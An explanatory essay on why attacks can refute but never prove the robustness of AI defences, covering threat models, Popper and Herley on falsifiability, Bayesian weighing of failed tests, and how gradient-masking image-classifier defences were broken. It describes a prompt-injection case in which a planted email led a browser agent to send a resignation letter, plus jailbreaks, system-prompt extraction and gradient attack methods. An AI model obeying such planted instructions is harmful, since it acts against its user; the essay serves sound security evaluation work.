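# Why testing can show that a defence is broken but cannot prove it robust

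## What does it mean to call a defence robust?

In computer security, a defence is a change to a system meant to stop an attacker from causing a particular kind of failure. The system may be a machine-learning model, which is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. A defence can then alter the model itself, for instance by training it further, or add something around it, such as a filter on its inputs. A defence is robust if no attack that it should withstand can defeat it. This definition means little until someone has specified who the attacker is and what they may do, because that determines which attacks the defence should withstand.

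### Three systems and their attackers

An image classifier is a model that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of categories. Suppose a car uses one to read road signs. An attacker shifts the colour values of the pixels in a photograph of a stop sign by amounts too small for a person to notice, and the classifier labels the result a speed-limit sign. The altered photograph is an adversarial example, an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a model gets it wrong. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists this error as a well-known case. A common defence is adversarial training, in which developers generate altered pictures while they train the model and teach it the correct labels for them.

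A chatbot runs on a language model, which produces text in reply to text. The model's developer trains it to refuse certain requests, such as for help with a weapon, but a user can reword a request until the model complies. An input that gets a language model to produce what its developer meant it to refuse is called a jailbreak. Developers defend against jailbreaks by training the model further to refuse, by placing standing instructions (the system prompt) ahead of every conversation, or by using a second model to check requests and replies and block the harmful ones.

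The third system is the agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser, which reads pages, clicks and types on the user's behalf. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a test in which a language model that OpenAI had trained to attack the agent planted an email in the user's inbox with instructions for the agent. When the user later asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, it came across the email, followed the instructions, and sent the user's chief executive a letter of resignation instead. In this kind of attack, called prompt injection, instructions hidden in material that a language model reads turn it away from its user's task. OpenAI then trained the agent against the attacks its attacker model had found and strengthened the safeguards around the agent, though it doubts that anyone will ever fully solve the problem. As Vassilev and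 colleagues point out, a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel, so the form of the text doesn't distinguish the user's instructions from a stranger's.

Jailbreaks and prompt injections can look alike, but they come from different people. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes a jailbreak as the user working against the developer. In a prompt injection, an outsider works against the user, who may lose private files or find that the assistant has sent messages in their name. Vassilev and colleagues also use "prompt injection" for instructions that users type in themselves, and call the outsider's version indirect.

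### The threat model

In a threat model, designers state the goals, knowledge and capabilities of the attacker that the defence should withstand.

Attackers can have different goals even against one kind of system. Someone attacking an image classifier may accept any wrong label or may need a particular one. Someone who writes malware wants a detector to classify it as harmless, and gains nothing if the detector classifies a harmless program as malicious.

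Capabilities cover what the attacker can change and what resources they have. Some limit is necessary, because an attacker who may rewrite the model's internal numbers, or paint over the stop sign until it shows something else, will defeat any classifier. Research on images usually limits the distance between the original picture and the altered one. The most common rule lets each colour value change by no more than a small amount, written ε (epsilon). In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that this is a poor match for real attackers, but argue that a model which fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against an attacker with more freedom. However, a model that withstands every tiny change to a picture may still be fooled by other changes, such as the black and white stickers that researchers have put on road signs to fool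 a classifier.

Distance matters less for language models, because the attacker can usually write anything, but only in certain places. The sender of an email, for example, controls the email but not the user's request or the system prompt. The attacker's capabilities also include the attack budget, which is the computation, queries, attempts, time and human labour they may use. Nasr and colleagues deliberately assume a large supply of computation because they want to know whether a defence works at all, not how hard it is to defeat.

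A claim that a defence is robust cannot be tested without a threat model. Suppose someone says only that a sign classifier is robust. If the claim covers every conceivable attack, painting over the sign refutes it. If the person can decide afterwards which attacks they meant, they can dismiss any failure. Carlini and colleagues describe this problem in terms of falsifiability, the requirement that some possible experiment could contradict a scientific claim. They argue that a defence without a threat model tends to be either impossible to falsify or trivially easy to falsify.

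The threat model also limits what counts as a break, which is a verified attack, within the threat model, that refutes the claim made for a defence. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a defence claimed to withstand changes with a total length of up to 1.5, where the length is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A researcher might fool it with changes of less than 0.1 to each colour value. That would be worth publishing, since it suggests that the defence has limited practical use, but it would not be a break. Small changes to many values add up. In a picture with 3,072 values, changing each by 0.1 gives a total length of about 5.5, far above the claimed limit of 1.5.

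### What the attacker knows

An attacker with white-box access has full knowledge of a model's internals. They can read its parameters (the numbers set during training), watch its intermediate states, and calculate how each small change to the input would affect the output. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs. Nasr and colleagues separate two versions of black-box access. In one, the model returns a score for every possible label or next word, so the attacker can see whether a failed attempt came close. In the other, it returns only its final answer. Vassilev and colleagues call intermediate cases grey-box, such as when an attacker knows a model's general design but not its parameters.

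One reason to assume white-box access, even for a model that sits on a company's servers, comes from cryptography. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published rules for military ciphers, including that a cipher should not depend on the secrecy of its design and should do no harm if it fell into enemy hands. Designs leak because armies lose equipment and staff take bribes, and replacing a design takes years, whereas a key can be changed quickly. Security engineers now apply Kerckhoffs's principle by assuming that the attacker knows everything about the system except a few replaceable secrets such as keys. Another reason is that a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so robustness under white-box access implies robustness under black-box access, but not the other way round.

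Carlini and colleagues allow a defender of a machine-learning model to keep something secret only if it is easy to replace after a leak and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Random numbers that the model draws afresh for each input meet both conditions, provided that the attacker knows the distribution they come from. A fixed set of random numbers that the defender adds to every output does not, because an attacker who knows the correct output can subtract it from the output they see and recover the numbers. A chatbot's system prompt also looks like a poor secret by this standard. Vassilev and colleagues report that, for certain models and datasets, a small set of fixed queries extracted more than 60% of the system prompts.

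### The average case and the worst case

Ordinary testing measures a classifier's average performance. The tester draws a few hundred or a few thousand pictures at random, counts the errors, and gets a fair estimate of how often the model will go wrong on similar pictures. An attacker instead searches for a picture the model gets wrong, and a failure too rare to affect the average is as useful to them as a common one.

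Random testing is bad at finding rare failures. Carlini and colleagues compare a system that never fails with one that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of showing any difference, whereas an adversary who searches for the failure may find it. If a capable adversary cannot make a system fail, the system is unlikely to fail by chance, which is one reason to study attacks even where nobody expects an attacker.

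Carlini and colleagues give a common mathematical definition of robustness in these terms, as the worst-case loss under a limit on the change:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{X}}\left[\max_{x':\,\mathcal{D}(x,x')<\epsilon} L\big(f(x'),y\big)\right]$$

In this expression, *f* is the model, *x* is an original input, and *y* is its correct label. The altered input is *x′*, and *f*(*x′*) is the model's output for it. *L* is the loss, a number that is low when the model's output agrees with *y* and high when it does not. 𝒟(*x*, *x′*) is the distance between the original and altered inputs, and ε is the limit on that distance. The "max" takes the highest loss that any *x′* within that limit produces, and 𝔼 averages that highest loss over pairs of inputs and labels drawn from 𝒳, the distribution of natural examples.

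The formula takes the highest loss that any permitted change to each picture can cause, then averages these losses over pictures. Without the "max", it would be the ordinary average loss that developers minimise when they train a model. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the result is the share of pictures that the model mislabels under at least one permitted change. Carlini and colleagues also give another measure, the average size of the smallest change that causes a wrong label.

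In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) based their training method on essentially the same expression. They observed that the maximisation inside the brackets is exactly the attacker's problem, and that training a robust model means choosing parameters that minimise the loss this attack can cause. If the loss is low at the true maximum, no permitted attack can succeed, because no other permitted change produces a higher loss.

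### Attack as search

Almost nobody can compute the true maximum. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, a small size that is common in research, has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, or 3,072 values in all. Each value is a whole number from 0 to 255. If the attacker can shift every value by up to 8 levels in either direction, each value has up to 17 possible settings (fewer if it lies near 0 or 255), and the picture has up to 17<sup>3,072</sup> variants, or about 10<sup>3,780</sup>. A computer that checked a trillion variants every second for a billion years would get through fewer than 10<sup>29</sup>.

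Attackers therefore try to choose a promising small part of the space to search. With white-box access, they can calculate the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the picture raises the loss fastest. They repeatedly take a step in that direction, keeping the total change within the limit. Mądry and colleagues ran this procedure on a handful of pictures, using 100,000 random starting points for each. The runs ended at many different local maxima of the loss, but the loss was similar at each. This is some evidence that the search was not missing much, though the researchers acknowledged that it could not rule out an isolated maximum with a far higher loss.

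Text poses the same problem. A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One standard attack searches for a string of 20 tokens to attach to a request. According to figures that Nasr and colleagues cite, it makes 512 queries in each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in all, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10<sup>94</sup> such strings.

Testers can try only some of the possible attacks, so a test's result depends on who searched and how. In a static attack, the tester uses inputs fixed in advance, such as a list of jailbreaks that worked on older models, and doesn't adapt them to the defence under test. In an adaptive attack, someone uses knowledge of the defence to design or adjust the attack to defeat it.

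For chatbots and assistants, testers usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of attack targets (such as harmful requests, or actions that a planted email should trigger) on which a given attack succeeds within a given budget. For classifiers, they usually report robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model still gets right under attack. This also depends on the attack as well as the model. Mądry and colleagues measured more than 64% for a network trained on CIFAR10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, when the attacker had no direct access to the network, and 46% against the strongest attack they had. The true figure, given by the maximum, could be lower than 46% but not higher.

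## Why does one successful attack outweigh many failed ones?

To call a defence broken is to claim that at least one attack that its threat model permits will succeed. To call it robust is to claim that none will. Each claim is the exact denial of the other. If *A* stands for the set of permitted attacks, they read:

$$\text{broken: } \exists\, a \in A \text{ such that } a \text{ succeeds} \qquad\quad \text{robust: } \forall\, a \in A,\ a \text{ fails}$$

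Suppose a company claims that no email can make its assistant forward private files to a stranger. A tester sends 10,000 different emails, and one of them works, so the claim is false. The 9,999 failures don't change that, because the company claimed that every email would fail. If all 10,000 had failed, the tester would have learned something about those emails but proved nothing about the rest. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a negative goal because defenders have to show that no attack works.

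Whether one successful attack refutes a claim depends on what was claimed. If the company claims only that an attacker can succeed against fewer than 1% of its users, one success isn't enough, and the tester has to find an attack that works on at least 1% of them. Published claims about classifiers are usually about rates like this. Testing can refute these claims too, but it still cannot prove them.

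### Measured accuracy as an upper bound

For a classifier, the usual claim is a figure for robust accuracy, such as 65%. Whatever attack produced the figure, the true value on the same pictures cannot exceed it, and the proof takes a few lines. Take *n* test pictures. For picture number *i*, let *r<sub>i</sub>* be 1 if the model gives the right label to every permitted version of the picture, including the unaltered one, and 0 if it gets any version wrong. Let *m<sub>i</sub>* be 1 if the model gives the right label to every version that the tester tried, and 0 otherwise. The tester tried only permitted versions, so wherever *r<sub>i</sub>* is 1, *m<sub>i</sub>* must be 1 as well. The reverse can fail, because a version that fools the model may exist and the tester may have missed it. Averaging over the pictures gives

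$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i$$

The left side is the true robust accuracy on these pictures, and the right side is the measured robust accuracy. They are equal only if the tester found an error on every picture that has one.

Suppose a model labels 950 of 1,000 unaltered pictures correctly, and an attack fools it on 300 of those 950. Its measured robust accuracy is 65%. A second attack fools it on only 250 of the 950, which alone would give 70%, but 150 of those 250 are pictures on which the first attack failed. Together the attacks fool the model on 450 pictures, so its true robust accuracy is at most 50%. Carlini and colleagues therefore advise testers to take the worst result for each picture across all attacks before averaging. Adding another attack can then lower the measured accuracy or leave it unchanged, but cannot raise it.

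A higher measured score does not necessarily mean a better defence. A defence that scores 60% against a poor attack may be weaker than one that scores 50% against a good attack. The average size of the smallest change that fools a model has the same problem, because if an attack succeeds with a change of size 0.3, the smallest successful change is 0.3 or less. A measured attack success rate, by contrast, is a lower bound on what the best permitted attack would achieve.

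These bounds apply to the cases in the test. A claim about all road signs also carries sampling error, about three percentage points either way for 1,000 randomly chosen pictures. To establish a lower bound on robust accuracy, someone has to prove that no permitted change causes an error, which is a different task from attacking the model.

### Dijkstra's multiplier

Programmers faced this problem long before anyone attacked an image classifier. Edsger Dijkstra's *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) describes a computer circuit that multiplied two whole numbers of 27 binary digits each. Each number can take about 134 million values, so there are 2<sup>54</sup> possible pairs, or about 18 quadrillion. One multiplication took tens of microseconds, so trying every pair would have taken more than 10,000 years.

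Anyone who treats such a circuit as a black box can test only a sample of the pairs, and Dijkstra objected that the sample might miss whole classes of critical multiplications. He also observed that the circuit would perform only a negligible fraction of the possible multiplications in its working life, yet its users needed all of them to be right because nobody knew in advance which ones they would request. A defence is in a worse position, because an attacker chooses the inputs and searches for ones that fail.

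Dijkstra concluded that programmers can use testing to show that a program has bugs, "but never to show their absence". He repeated the point in his *ACM Turing Lecture 1972*, where he argued that a programmer should develop a proof of correctness alongside the program instead of writing the program and testing it afterwards. In both texts he proposed reasoning from a mechanism's structure instead of treating it as a black box. He could ask programmers to write programs whose structure made such reasoning easy, but developers of a neural network don't write its parameters, and full access to millions of numbers doesn't by itself explain what they do.

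Taken literally, the remark goes too far. The software writer Hillel Wayne points out in *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* that a tester can prove a function with finitely many inputs correct by trying them all. Even when the inputs are infinite, tests show that the program has no bug on the inputs tried. How large a set can be tested in full depends on the hardware. A processor that checked a billion products a second could test every product of Dijkstra's multiplier in about seven months, but it could check only a negligible fraction of the 10<sup>3,780</sup> permitted versions of one small picture.

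### Popper on refutation

The philosopher Karl Popper (1902–1994) made the same asymmetry the centre of his account of science. *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, the opening chapter of his *Logic of Scientific Discovery*, uses the example of swans. Seeing any number of white swans does not justify the conclusion that all swans are white, but seeing one black swan refutes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* generalises this. "All As are X" is equivalent to "No A is not-X", so a single A that is not X refutes it. The law of the conservation of energy can take the same form, since it amounts to the statement that there is no perpetual motion machine. A claim of robustness amounts to the statement that there is no successful permitted attack, so one such attack refutes it, just as a working perpetual motion machine would refute the law.

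Popper thought it was a strength of a theory that an experiment could refute it. He complained that psychoanalysts could explain any human behaviour, so no observation could show them they were wrong. A claim of robustness with a clear threat model meets Popper's standard, because everyone knows in advance what would refute it.

Someone who says only that a defence must be breakable somehow doesn't risk being refuted by a test. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* illustrates this problem using the statement that unicorns exist. Failing to see a unicorn in one place doesn't show that there are none elsewhere. Similarly, a hundred failed attacks don't refute a sceptic's belief that a better one exists. They may make that belief less reasonable, but to settle the matter the sceptic has to produce an attack that works.

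Even a refutation depends on people accepting the observation behind it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, measurement error and observer bias can produce results that only seem to contradict a theory, so Popper required that others be able to test the observation too. This is usually easy for an image classifier, since anyone with the model can feed it the altered picture and read the label. It can be much harder for a chatbot, because people may disagree about whether a reply was harmful, and testers sometimes wrongly report that an attack succeeded.

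### Claims about security that nobody can refute

In *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley (2016) draws a less familiar consequence from the asymmetry. He considers an object *x*, such as a bank account password, that protects an asset, and defines *Y* as the set of all *x* for which bad outcomes will be avoided. He doesn't define a bad outcome, and requires only that people recognise one when it happens.

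If a thief guesses the password and empties the account, the password was not in *Y*, but the absence of a theft so far doesn't show that it is in *Y*, because the theft may come tomorrow. Herley calls a set untestable when no observation can show that something belongs to it, and *Y* is untestable because membership depends on a future with no end date. Waiting a year would settle a prediction that a thief will guess the password within that year, but the owner wants the account to stay safe after the year is over.

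He then considers the claim that some property is necessary for security, for instance that a secure password must have at least eight characters, including capitals and symbols. To refute it, someone would have to find a secure password without the property, which would be a member of *Y*. Nobody can observe that anything is a member of *Y*, so no observation can refute the claim. Herley had used a password of six lower-case letters at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but that doesn't refute the rule, since someone may still guess the password. In IEEE's *Cormac Herley Rethinks How We Measure Cybercrime's Impact and Cybersecurity's Effectiveness* (2017), an interview about this work, he stresses that such a rule cannot be contradicted, whether or not it is right.

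A single counterexample refutes a claim that a measure is sufficient. If someone says that every random password of more than 40 characters is safe from guessing, one guessed password of that kind proves them wrong. Calling a defence robust is the same kind of claim, because it means that having the defence is enough to withstand every permitted attack, so one successful attack refutes it. People go wrong when they move from saying that a measure is enough to saying that nothing less will do. The same evidence seems to support both claims, but only the first, weaker claim is open to correction.

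Defensive measures therefore accumulate. A new attack, or even a suspected one, is a reason to add a measure, but no observation could justify removing one. Herley's example is the advice to choose a different password for every account. This is sufficient to stop a theft at one site from exposing accounts at others, but requiring it of everyone soon becomes absurd. A person with 100 accounts and passwords of modest strength (40 random bits each) would have to memorise 4,525 random bits, 4,000 for the passwords and the rest for which password goes with which account. Herley equates this with memorising 1,362 digits of π. The advice also doesn't help people who can't follow all of it. When other researchers asked 231 security experts to rate the importance of various recommendations, their answers differed widely.

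A more cautious advocate might claim only that a measure improves security. One way to test this is to compare people who use the measure with people who don't. If the two groups fare equally well, the advocate has several replies. The measure may help only during an attack, as lifeboats help only when a ship sinks. Attackers may be using an easier route for now and may come back to this one later. Or the attack may be so rare, say one user in a million each year, that only a study of millions of people over several years would show a difference. Each reply can be true, but if the advocate would accept no possible result as evidence against the measure, nobody can refute the claim.

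As a partial remedy, Herley proposes stating in advance when the measure should make a visible difference. The developer of a chatbot could claim that a new filter halves the success rate of a specified attack within a specified budget, then run the attack with and without the filter. If the rates are the same, the claim is false. A developer who claims only that the chatbot would be unsafe without the filter hasn't said what result would count against that claim.

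Herley considers two other definitions of security, and both resemble ideas in machine learning. Under the first, a system is secure if it meets a list of goals. Anybody can check the list, but an attacker can still cause harm by doing something that isn't on it. People usually respond by making the list longer, and Herley observes that in doing so they concede the list was never the real aim. Similarly, a defence that has passed a fixed set of static attacks can still fail against an attack outside that set. Under the second definition, a system is secure if a bad outcome *cannot* happen, not just if it won't. Robustness is this kind of property. A weak password that nobody ever tries to guess will never cause harm, but it isn't robust. With this definition, we no longer have to wait to see whether harm occurs, but we still can't observe security, because nobody can watch every possible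 attack fail.

The same reasoning applies to the assumptions in a threat model. If designers wrongly assume that an attacker cannot do something, a successful attack will expose the mistake. But Herley argues that no observation will ever reveal the opposite mistake, which is to assume that an attacker can do something no real attacker can. For example, researchers who defend classifiers against someone with exact control over every pixel could be defending against an attacker who doesn't exist, and they couldn't learn this from experience.

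### Finite tests in other sciences

One objection is that every science generalises from a finite number of tests. Physicists rely on gravity without having dropped every stone, and doctors prescribe drugs that have not been tested on every patient. If they can accept the lack of a complete proof, it is hard to see why someone who tests a defence should not.

The objection is right that certainty is too much to ask, but it leaves out why ordinary tests can be trusted. They sample the conditions that will matter later. The patients in a good trial resemble the patients who will take the drug, so a side effect that is rare in the trial will be rare in use. An attacker looks for the conditions under which a system fails and creates them on purpose, instead of drawing inputs from the conditions that were tested.

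Carlini and colleagues give the example of a one-in-a-billion fault, which a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing. If people use a system with this fault a million times a day and nobody is trying to break it, the fault will appear about once in 1,000 days, so a million clean tests are a fair guide to ordinary use. But an attacker who finds an input that triggers the fault can send it repeatedly and make the system fail every time, and the clean tests provide almost no evidence about whether an attacker can do this.

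In their review *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, Herley and van Oorschot (2017) warn against making too much of this difference. They quote colleagues who say that intelligent opponents set security apart from every other field, since nature doesn't invent new storms to defeat better bridges. They reply that biologists also study things that adapt, such as evolving pathogens, and that people in unscientific fields have often cited special difficulties to avoid scientific standards. Popper's demand that a claim be open to refutation applies whether or not the thing being studied adapts. This seems right, and it is compatible with the distinction between sampling and searching. Researchers who face an adaptive opponent still have to test their claims, but different tests are worth running. To learn how a defence fares against someone who searches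 for failures, a tester has to search for them too.

By that standard, the review finds much security research wanting, because researchers too often collect observations that agree with what they already believe. In 1978 Robert Morris and Ken Thompson recommended that passwords include capitals, digits and symbols, on the assumption that users would then choose something close to random. Hardly anyone checked this for three decades. When researchers obtained data, they found that the rules didn't have the predicted effect. The review praises a study that looked for evidence against forced password changes. Its researchers tried to guess people's new passwords from their old ones. Many were easy to guess, which undermined the reason for forcing the changes.

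Herley and van Oorschot also argue that successful attacks are not all equally valuable. If everyone already believed a system was insecure, another attack on it tests no belief anyone held. An attack matters most when it contradicts a claim or exposes an assumption that other designers share. Finding one more bug in one more program may be useful to the people who run it, but it teaches researchers little.

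### How much a failed attack tells

Failed attacks are still some evidence that a defence is robust, though Popper was unwilling to express their weight as a probability. He called a theory that survives severe tests "corroborated" and said it had "proved its mettle", but he denied that passing tests could show it to be true or even probable. Most people who have to decide whether to rely on a defence will want to know how probable it is that the defence is robust. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows what they need to know to work that out.

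Let *p* be the probability, before the test, that the defence is robust. Let *b* be the probability that the test finds no attack although a working one exists. Assume also that the tester never reports a false success, so that a robust defence always passes. A test can come up empty because the defence is robust, which has probability *p*, or because the defence is breakable and the tester missed the attack, which has probability (1 − *p*)*b*. The probability that the defence is robust, given that the test found nothing, is therefore

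$$P(\text{robust} \mid \text{no attack found}) = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,b}$$

Suppose *p* is 0.1, which is not too harsh given how many published defences attackers have later broken. If the test misses nine breakable defences in ten, so that *b* is 0.9, finding no attack raises the probability that the defence is robust from 10% to 11%. If the test misses only one in twenty, so that *b* is 0.05, the probability rises to 69%. In both cases, the testers might report that they found no successful attack.

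| Probability of robustness before the test | After a failed test with *b* = 0.9 | With *b* = 0.5 | With *b* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1% | 2% | 17% |
| 10% | 11% | 18% | 69% |
| 50% | 53% | 67% | 95% |

A verified break reduces the probability that the defence is robust to zero, whatever it was before. It stays at zero however many other attacks fail, before or after, because no attack can succeed against a robust defence.

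The formula also applies to the million random tests. If the only alternative to a perfect system is one with the one-in-a-billion fault, *b* is about 0.999, and a starting probability of 10% becomes 10.01%. A test with many attempts is still uninformative if the attempts together had little chance of finding the flaw.

Variety matters for the same reason. Ten independent tests, each with a *b* of 0.9, would all miss a working attack only about 35% of the time, so if all ten failed, a 10% starting probability that the defence is robust would rise to 24%. But if the ten attacks fail for a common reason, running them all is little better than running one, and the probability rises only to about 11%. Carlini and colleagues note that two popular gradient attacks are nearly identical except for a random first step, and they advise testers to replace one of such a pair with a substantially different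 attack.

### Severe tests

The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo has built a theory of evidence around the quantity that *b* measures. In her account, a claim has passed a severe test only if the test would very probably have exposed any flaws in the claim. If the test had little chance of exposing them, finding none is poor evidence for the claim. For a defence, the chance of exposure is 1 − *b*. A list of old jailbreaks that a new model refuses is a mild test, because those jailbreaks might well fail against a weak defence too. A determined attack by skilled people who know how the defence works is a more severe test.

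Mayo doesn't attach prior probabilities to hypotheses as Bayesians do, but readers can accept her point about tests without settling that dispute. Reasonable people may start from very different values of *p*, because it reflects what they believed before the test, while *b* describes how good the test was at catching breakable defences. Readers who started at 1% and 50% will still disagree after the test, but both should learn more from a test with a *b* of 0.05 than from one with a *b* of 0.9.

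Estimating *b* is hard, especially for a new kind of defence. The natural method is to count how often the test missed the attack on defences now known to be breakable. Suppose a team tests 20 defences and breaks 12, and other researchers later break 6 of the remaining 8. The team missed 6 of the 18 defences known to be breakable, which suggests a *b* of 33%. If the last two are also breakable, the team really missed 8 of 20, or 40%. A miss is recorded only after somebody else finds the attack, so this method tends to underestimate *b*.

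Even an accurate record covers only past defences. Researchers developed and tuned existing attacks against earlier designs, and Carlini and colleagues warn that such attacks have a good chance of working badly, or failing outright, against a new one. A *b* of 5% on familiar designs could be 80% on an unfamiliar one, and the test report would look the same in both cases. Carlini and colleagues add that attacks very often fail because the tester made a correctable mistake in applying them. A tester who overlooks the mistake will attribute the failure to the strength of the defence. Designers who test their own work are especially likely to make this error, because they have spent months trying to make attacks fail.

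The breakable defences that survive a test also tend to have the best-hidden flaws. If the same team repeats the same search on these defences, it is looking for the attacks its methods are worst at finding, so its *b* is higher the second time.

Testers can learn something about *b* by attacking systems they know are weak. Carlini and colleagues recommend trying any new attack on defences that others have already broken, and on models that the testers have deliberately made flawed. If the attack fails there, its failure against the new defence is very weak evidence that the defence is robust. If it succeeds, the testers have evidence that they can find flaws of that kind. They still don't know how often they would miss other kinds of flaw, which they are most likely to meet in a new design.

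## Why did defences for image classifiers pass their tests and then fail?

By 2018, researchers who proposed a defence for an image classifier usually tested it with an attack that follows the gradient of the loss. Many defences withstood this attack, and their designers reported them as robust. Other researchers then broke most of them without making larger changes to the pictures. The defended classifiers still had adversarial examples, but the defences had spoiled the gradient, so the attack searched in useless directions or didn't move at all.

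### Following the gradient

The standard attack, projected gradient descent, repeats four operations. The attacker runs the current picture through the model to get the loss, then computes the gradient. For a picture with 3,072 colour values, this is a list of 3,072 numbers, each giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that value rose. The attacker moves every value a small step in the direction that raises the loss. If a value has now moved too far from the original, the attacker brings it back to the edge of the permitted range. Mądry and colleagues write one round of this as

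$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here *x<sup>t</sup>* is the picture after *t* rounds, *y* is the correct label, θ stands for the model's parameters, and ∇<sub>x</sub>*L* is the gradient. The function sgn keeps only the sign of each number in the gradient, so every value moves by the same amount, α, up or down. 𝒮 is the set of permitted changes, and Π replaces a picture outside the permitted range with the nearest one inside it. (The attacker is climbing, despite the name, because raising the loss is the same as lowering its negative.)

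Suppose a colour value starts at 120, the limit is 8 levels and the step is 2. If the gradient is positive every time, the value rises to 122, 124, 126 and 128. A fifth step would take it to 130, so the attacker returns it to 128. If the gradient turns negative, perhaps because other values have changed, the value falls.

The fast gradient sign method needs less computation because it moves every value by the full limit in a single step. This works well if the loss rises in nearly a straight line, but otherwise the attacker overshoots. On the CIFAR10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained, accuracy was 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven smaller steps and 45.8% under twenty. The network and the limit were the same each time, so a less thorough search alone could have made the network look about ten percentage points more robust.

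All these attacks depend on a usable gradient. If the gradient is zero, the attack doesn't change the image, and if it points the wrong way, taking more steps doesn't help. Gradient masking occurs when a defence makes gradient-based search fail even though adversarial examples still exist.

### Ten detectors

Some designers tried to detect adversarial examples and reject them rather than trying to label them correctly. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten such detectors from seven recent papers. Six were much less effective than their designers believed, even when the attacker didn't know there was a detector. All ten failed when the attacker did know. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data.

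One detector was a classifier trained to recognise an extra category, "adversarial". On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, it caught 98.5% of the adversarial examples that Carlini and Wagner had made without taking the detector into account. When they attacked the classifier with its extra category included, they succeeded every time and needed to change the images only about 10% more.

Another detector ran each picture through the network repeatedly, switching off different random parts each time, on the theory that an adversarial example would get inconsistent answers. Carlini and Wagner first attacked it by combining the classifier and the detector into one function, as they had with other detectors, but it still caught 60% of their pictures. A tester who stopped there could have reported a partly successful defence. They found that the detector's measure of inconsistency varied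 over several orders of magnitude, so the search could not balance fooling the detector against keeping the change to the picture small. They replaced the loss with the sum of the losses of many fixed copies of the network, each with different parts switched off, and the attack then succeeded 98% of the time.

The detector did force attackers to make changes about five times larger on CIFAR10, though people still couldn't see them. Carlini and Wagner considered it the only one of the ten they had not completely broken.

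### Nine defences at one conference

A year later, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. They selected the nine papers that claimed white-box robustness but gave no mathematical proof, and attacked each defence under the threat model its designers had chosen.

Seven of the nine defences relied on masked gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partly. The table compares accuracy under the designers' own attacks with accuracy under the new ones.

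| Defence | What it does | Pictures | Accuracy under the designers' attack | Accuracy in Athalye and colleagues' study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros | CIFAR10 | 50% | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Detects adversarial examples from their distances to other pictures | CIFAR10 | No attack succeeded | 5% |
| Input transformations | Cleans the picture, for instance by compressing it | ImageNet | Over 60% | 0% |
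| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches off random parts of the network | CIFAR10 | One-step attack only | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Resizes the picture and adds a border, both at random | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Moves the picture towards one that a model of natural pictures finds likely | CIFAR10 | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Replaces the picture with a similar one from a picture generator | MNIST | Over 95% (strongest version) | 55% |
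| Adversarial training | Trains the network on adversarial examples | CIFAR10 | 46% | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Trains one network on adversarial examples made for another | CIFAR10 | 16% | 15% |

CIFAR10 has ten categories, so PixelDefend's 9% is no better than guessing. ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 categories. For most of the defences, each colour value could change by at most 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 8 levels out of 256. The limit was half that for cascade adversarial training, and for the input transformations and Defense-GAN it applied to the overall size of the change. Thermometer encoding, the input transformations and PixelDefend were also proposed in combination with adversarial training, but the table gives results for each defence alone.

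Two of the breaks need qualifying. The researchers behind local intrinsic dimensionality said that they intended it as a way to study adversarial examples, not as a defence, although they had reported that it was hard to evade. The designers of the input transformations suggested that their defence might be stronger against an attacker who didn't know exactly how it rebuilt the picture. This claim is narrower than the white-box claim that Athalye and colleagues tested.

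### Shattered gradients

Athalye and colleagues found that these defences spoiled the gradient in three ways. In one, called a shattered gradient, the gradient doesn't exist or is wrong, usually because the defence includes a step whose output jumps instead of varying smoothly.

Suppose, for example, that a defence cleans images by rounding every colour value to the nearest multiple of 32 before the classifier receives them, to try to remove small malicious changes. (This is called bit-depth reduction, and it was one of the input transformations in the study.) Take a value of 107, which the attacker may change by up to 8 levels. The defence rounds 106, 107 and 108 all to 96, so a tiny change to the value has no effect on what the classifier receives. The gradient is therefore zero, and it gives the attacker no direction in which to change the value.

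The weakness is still there. If the attacker raises the value by 5, to 112, the cleaner rounds it to 128, and the classifier's input changes by 32 levels, more than six times the attacker's change. If the values in a picture are spread evenly, half of them are close enough to a rounding boundary for the attacker to do this.

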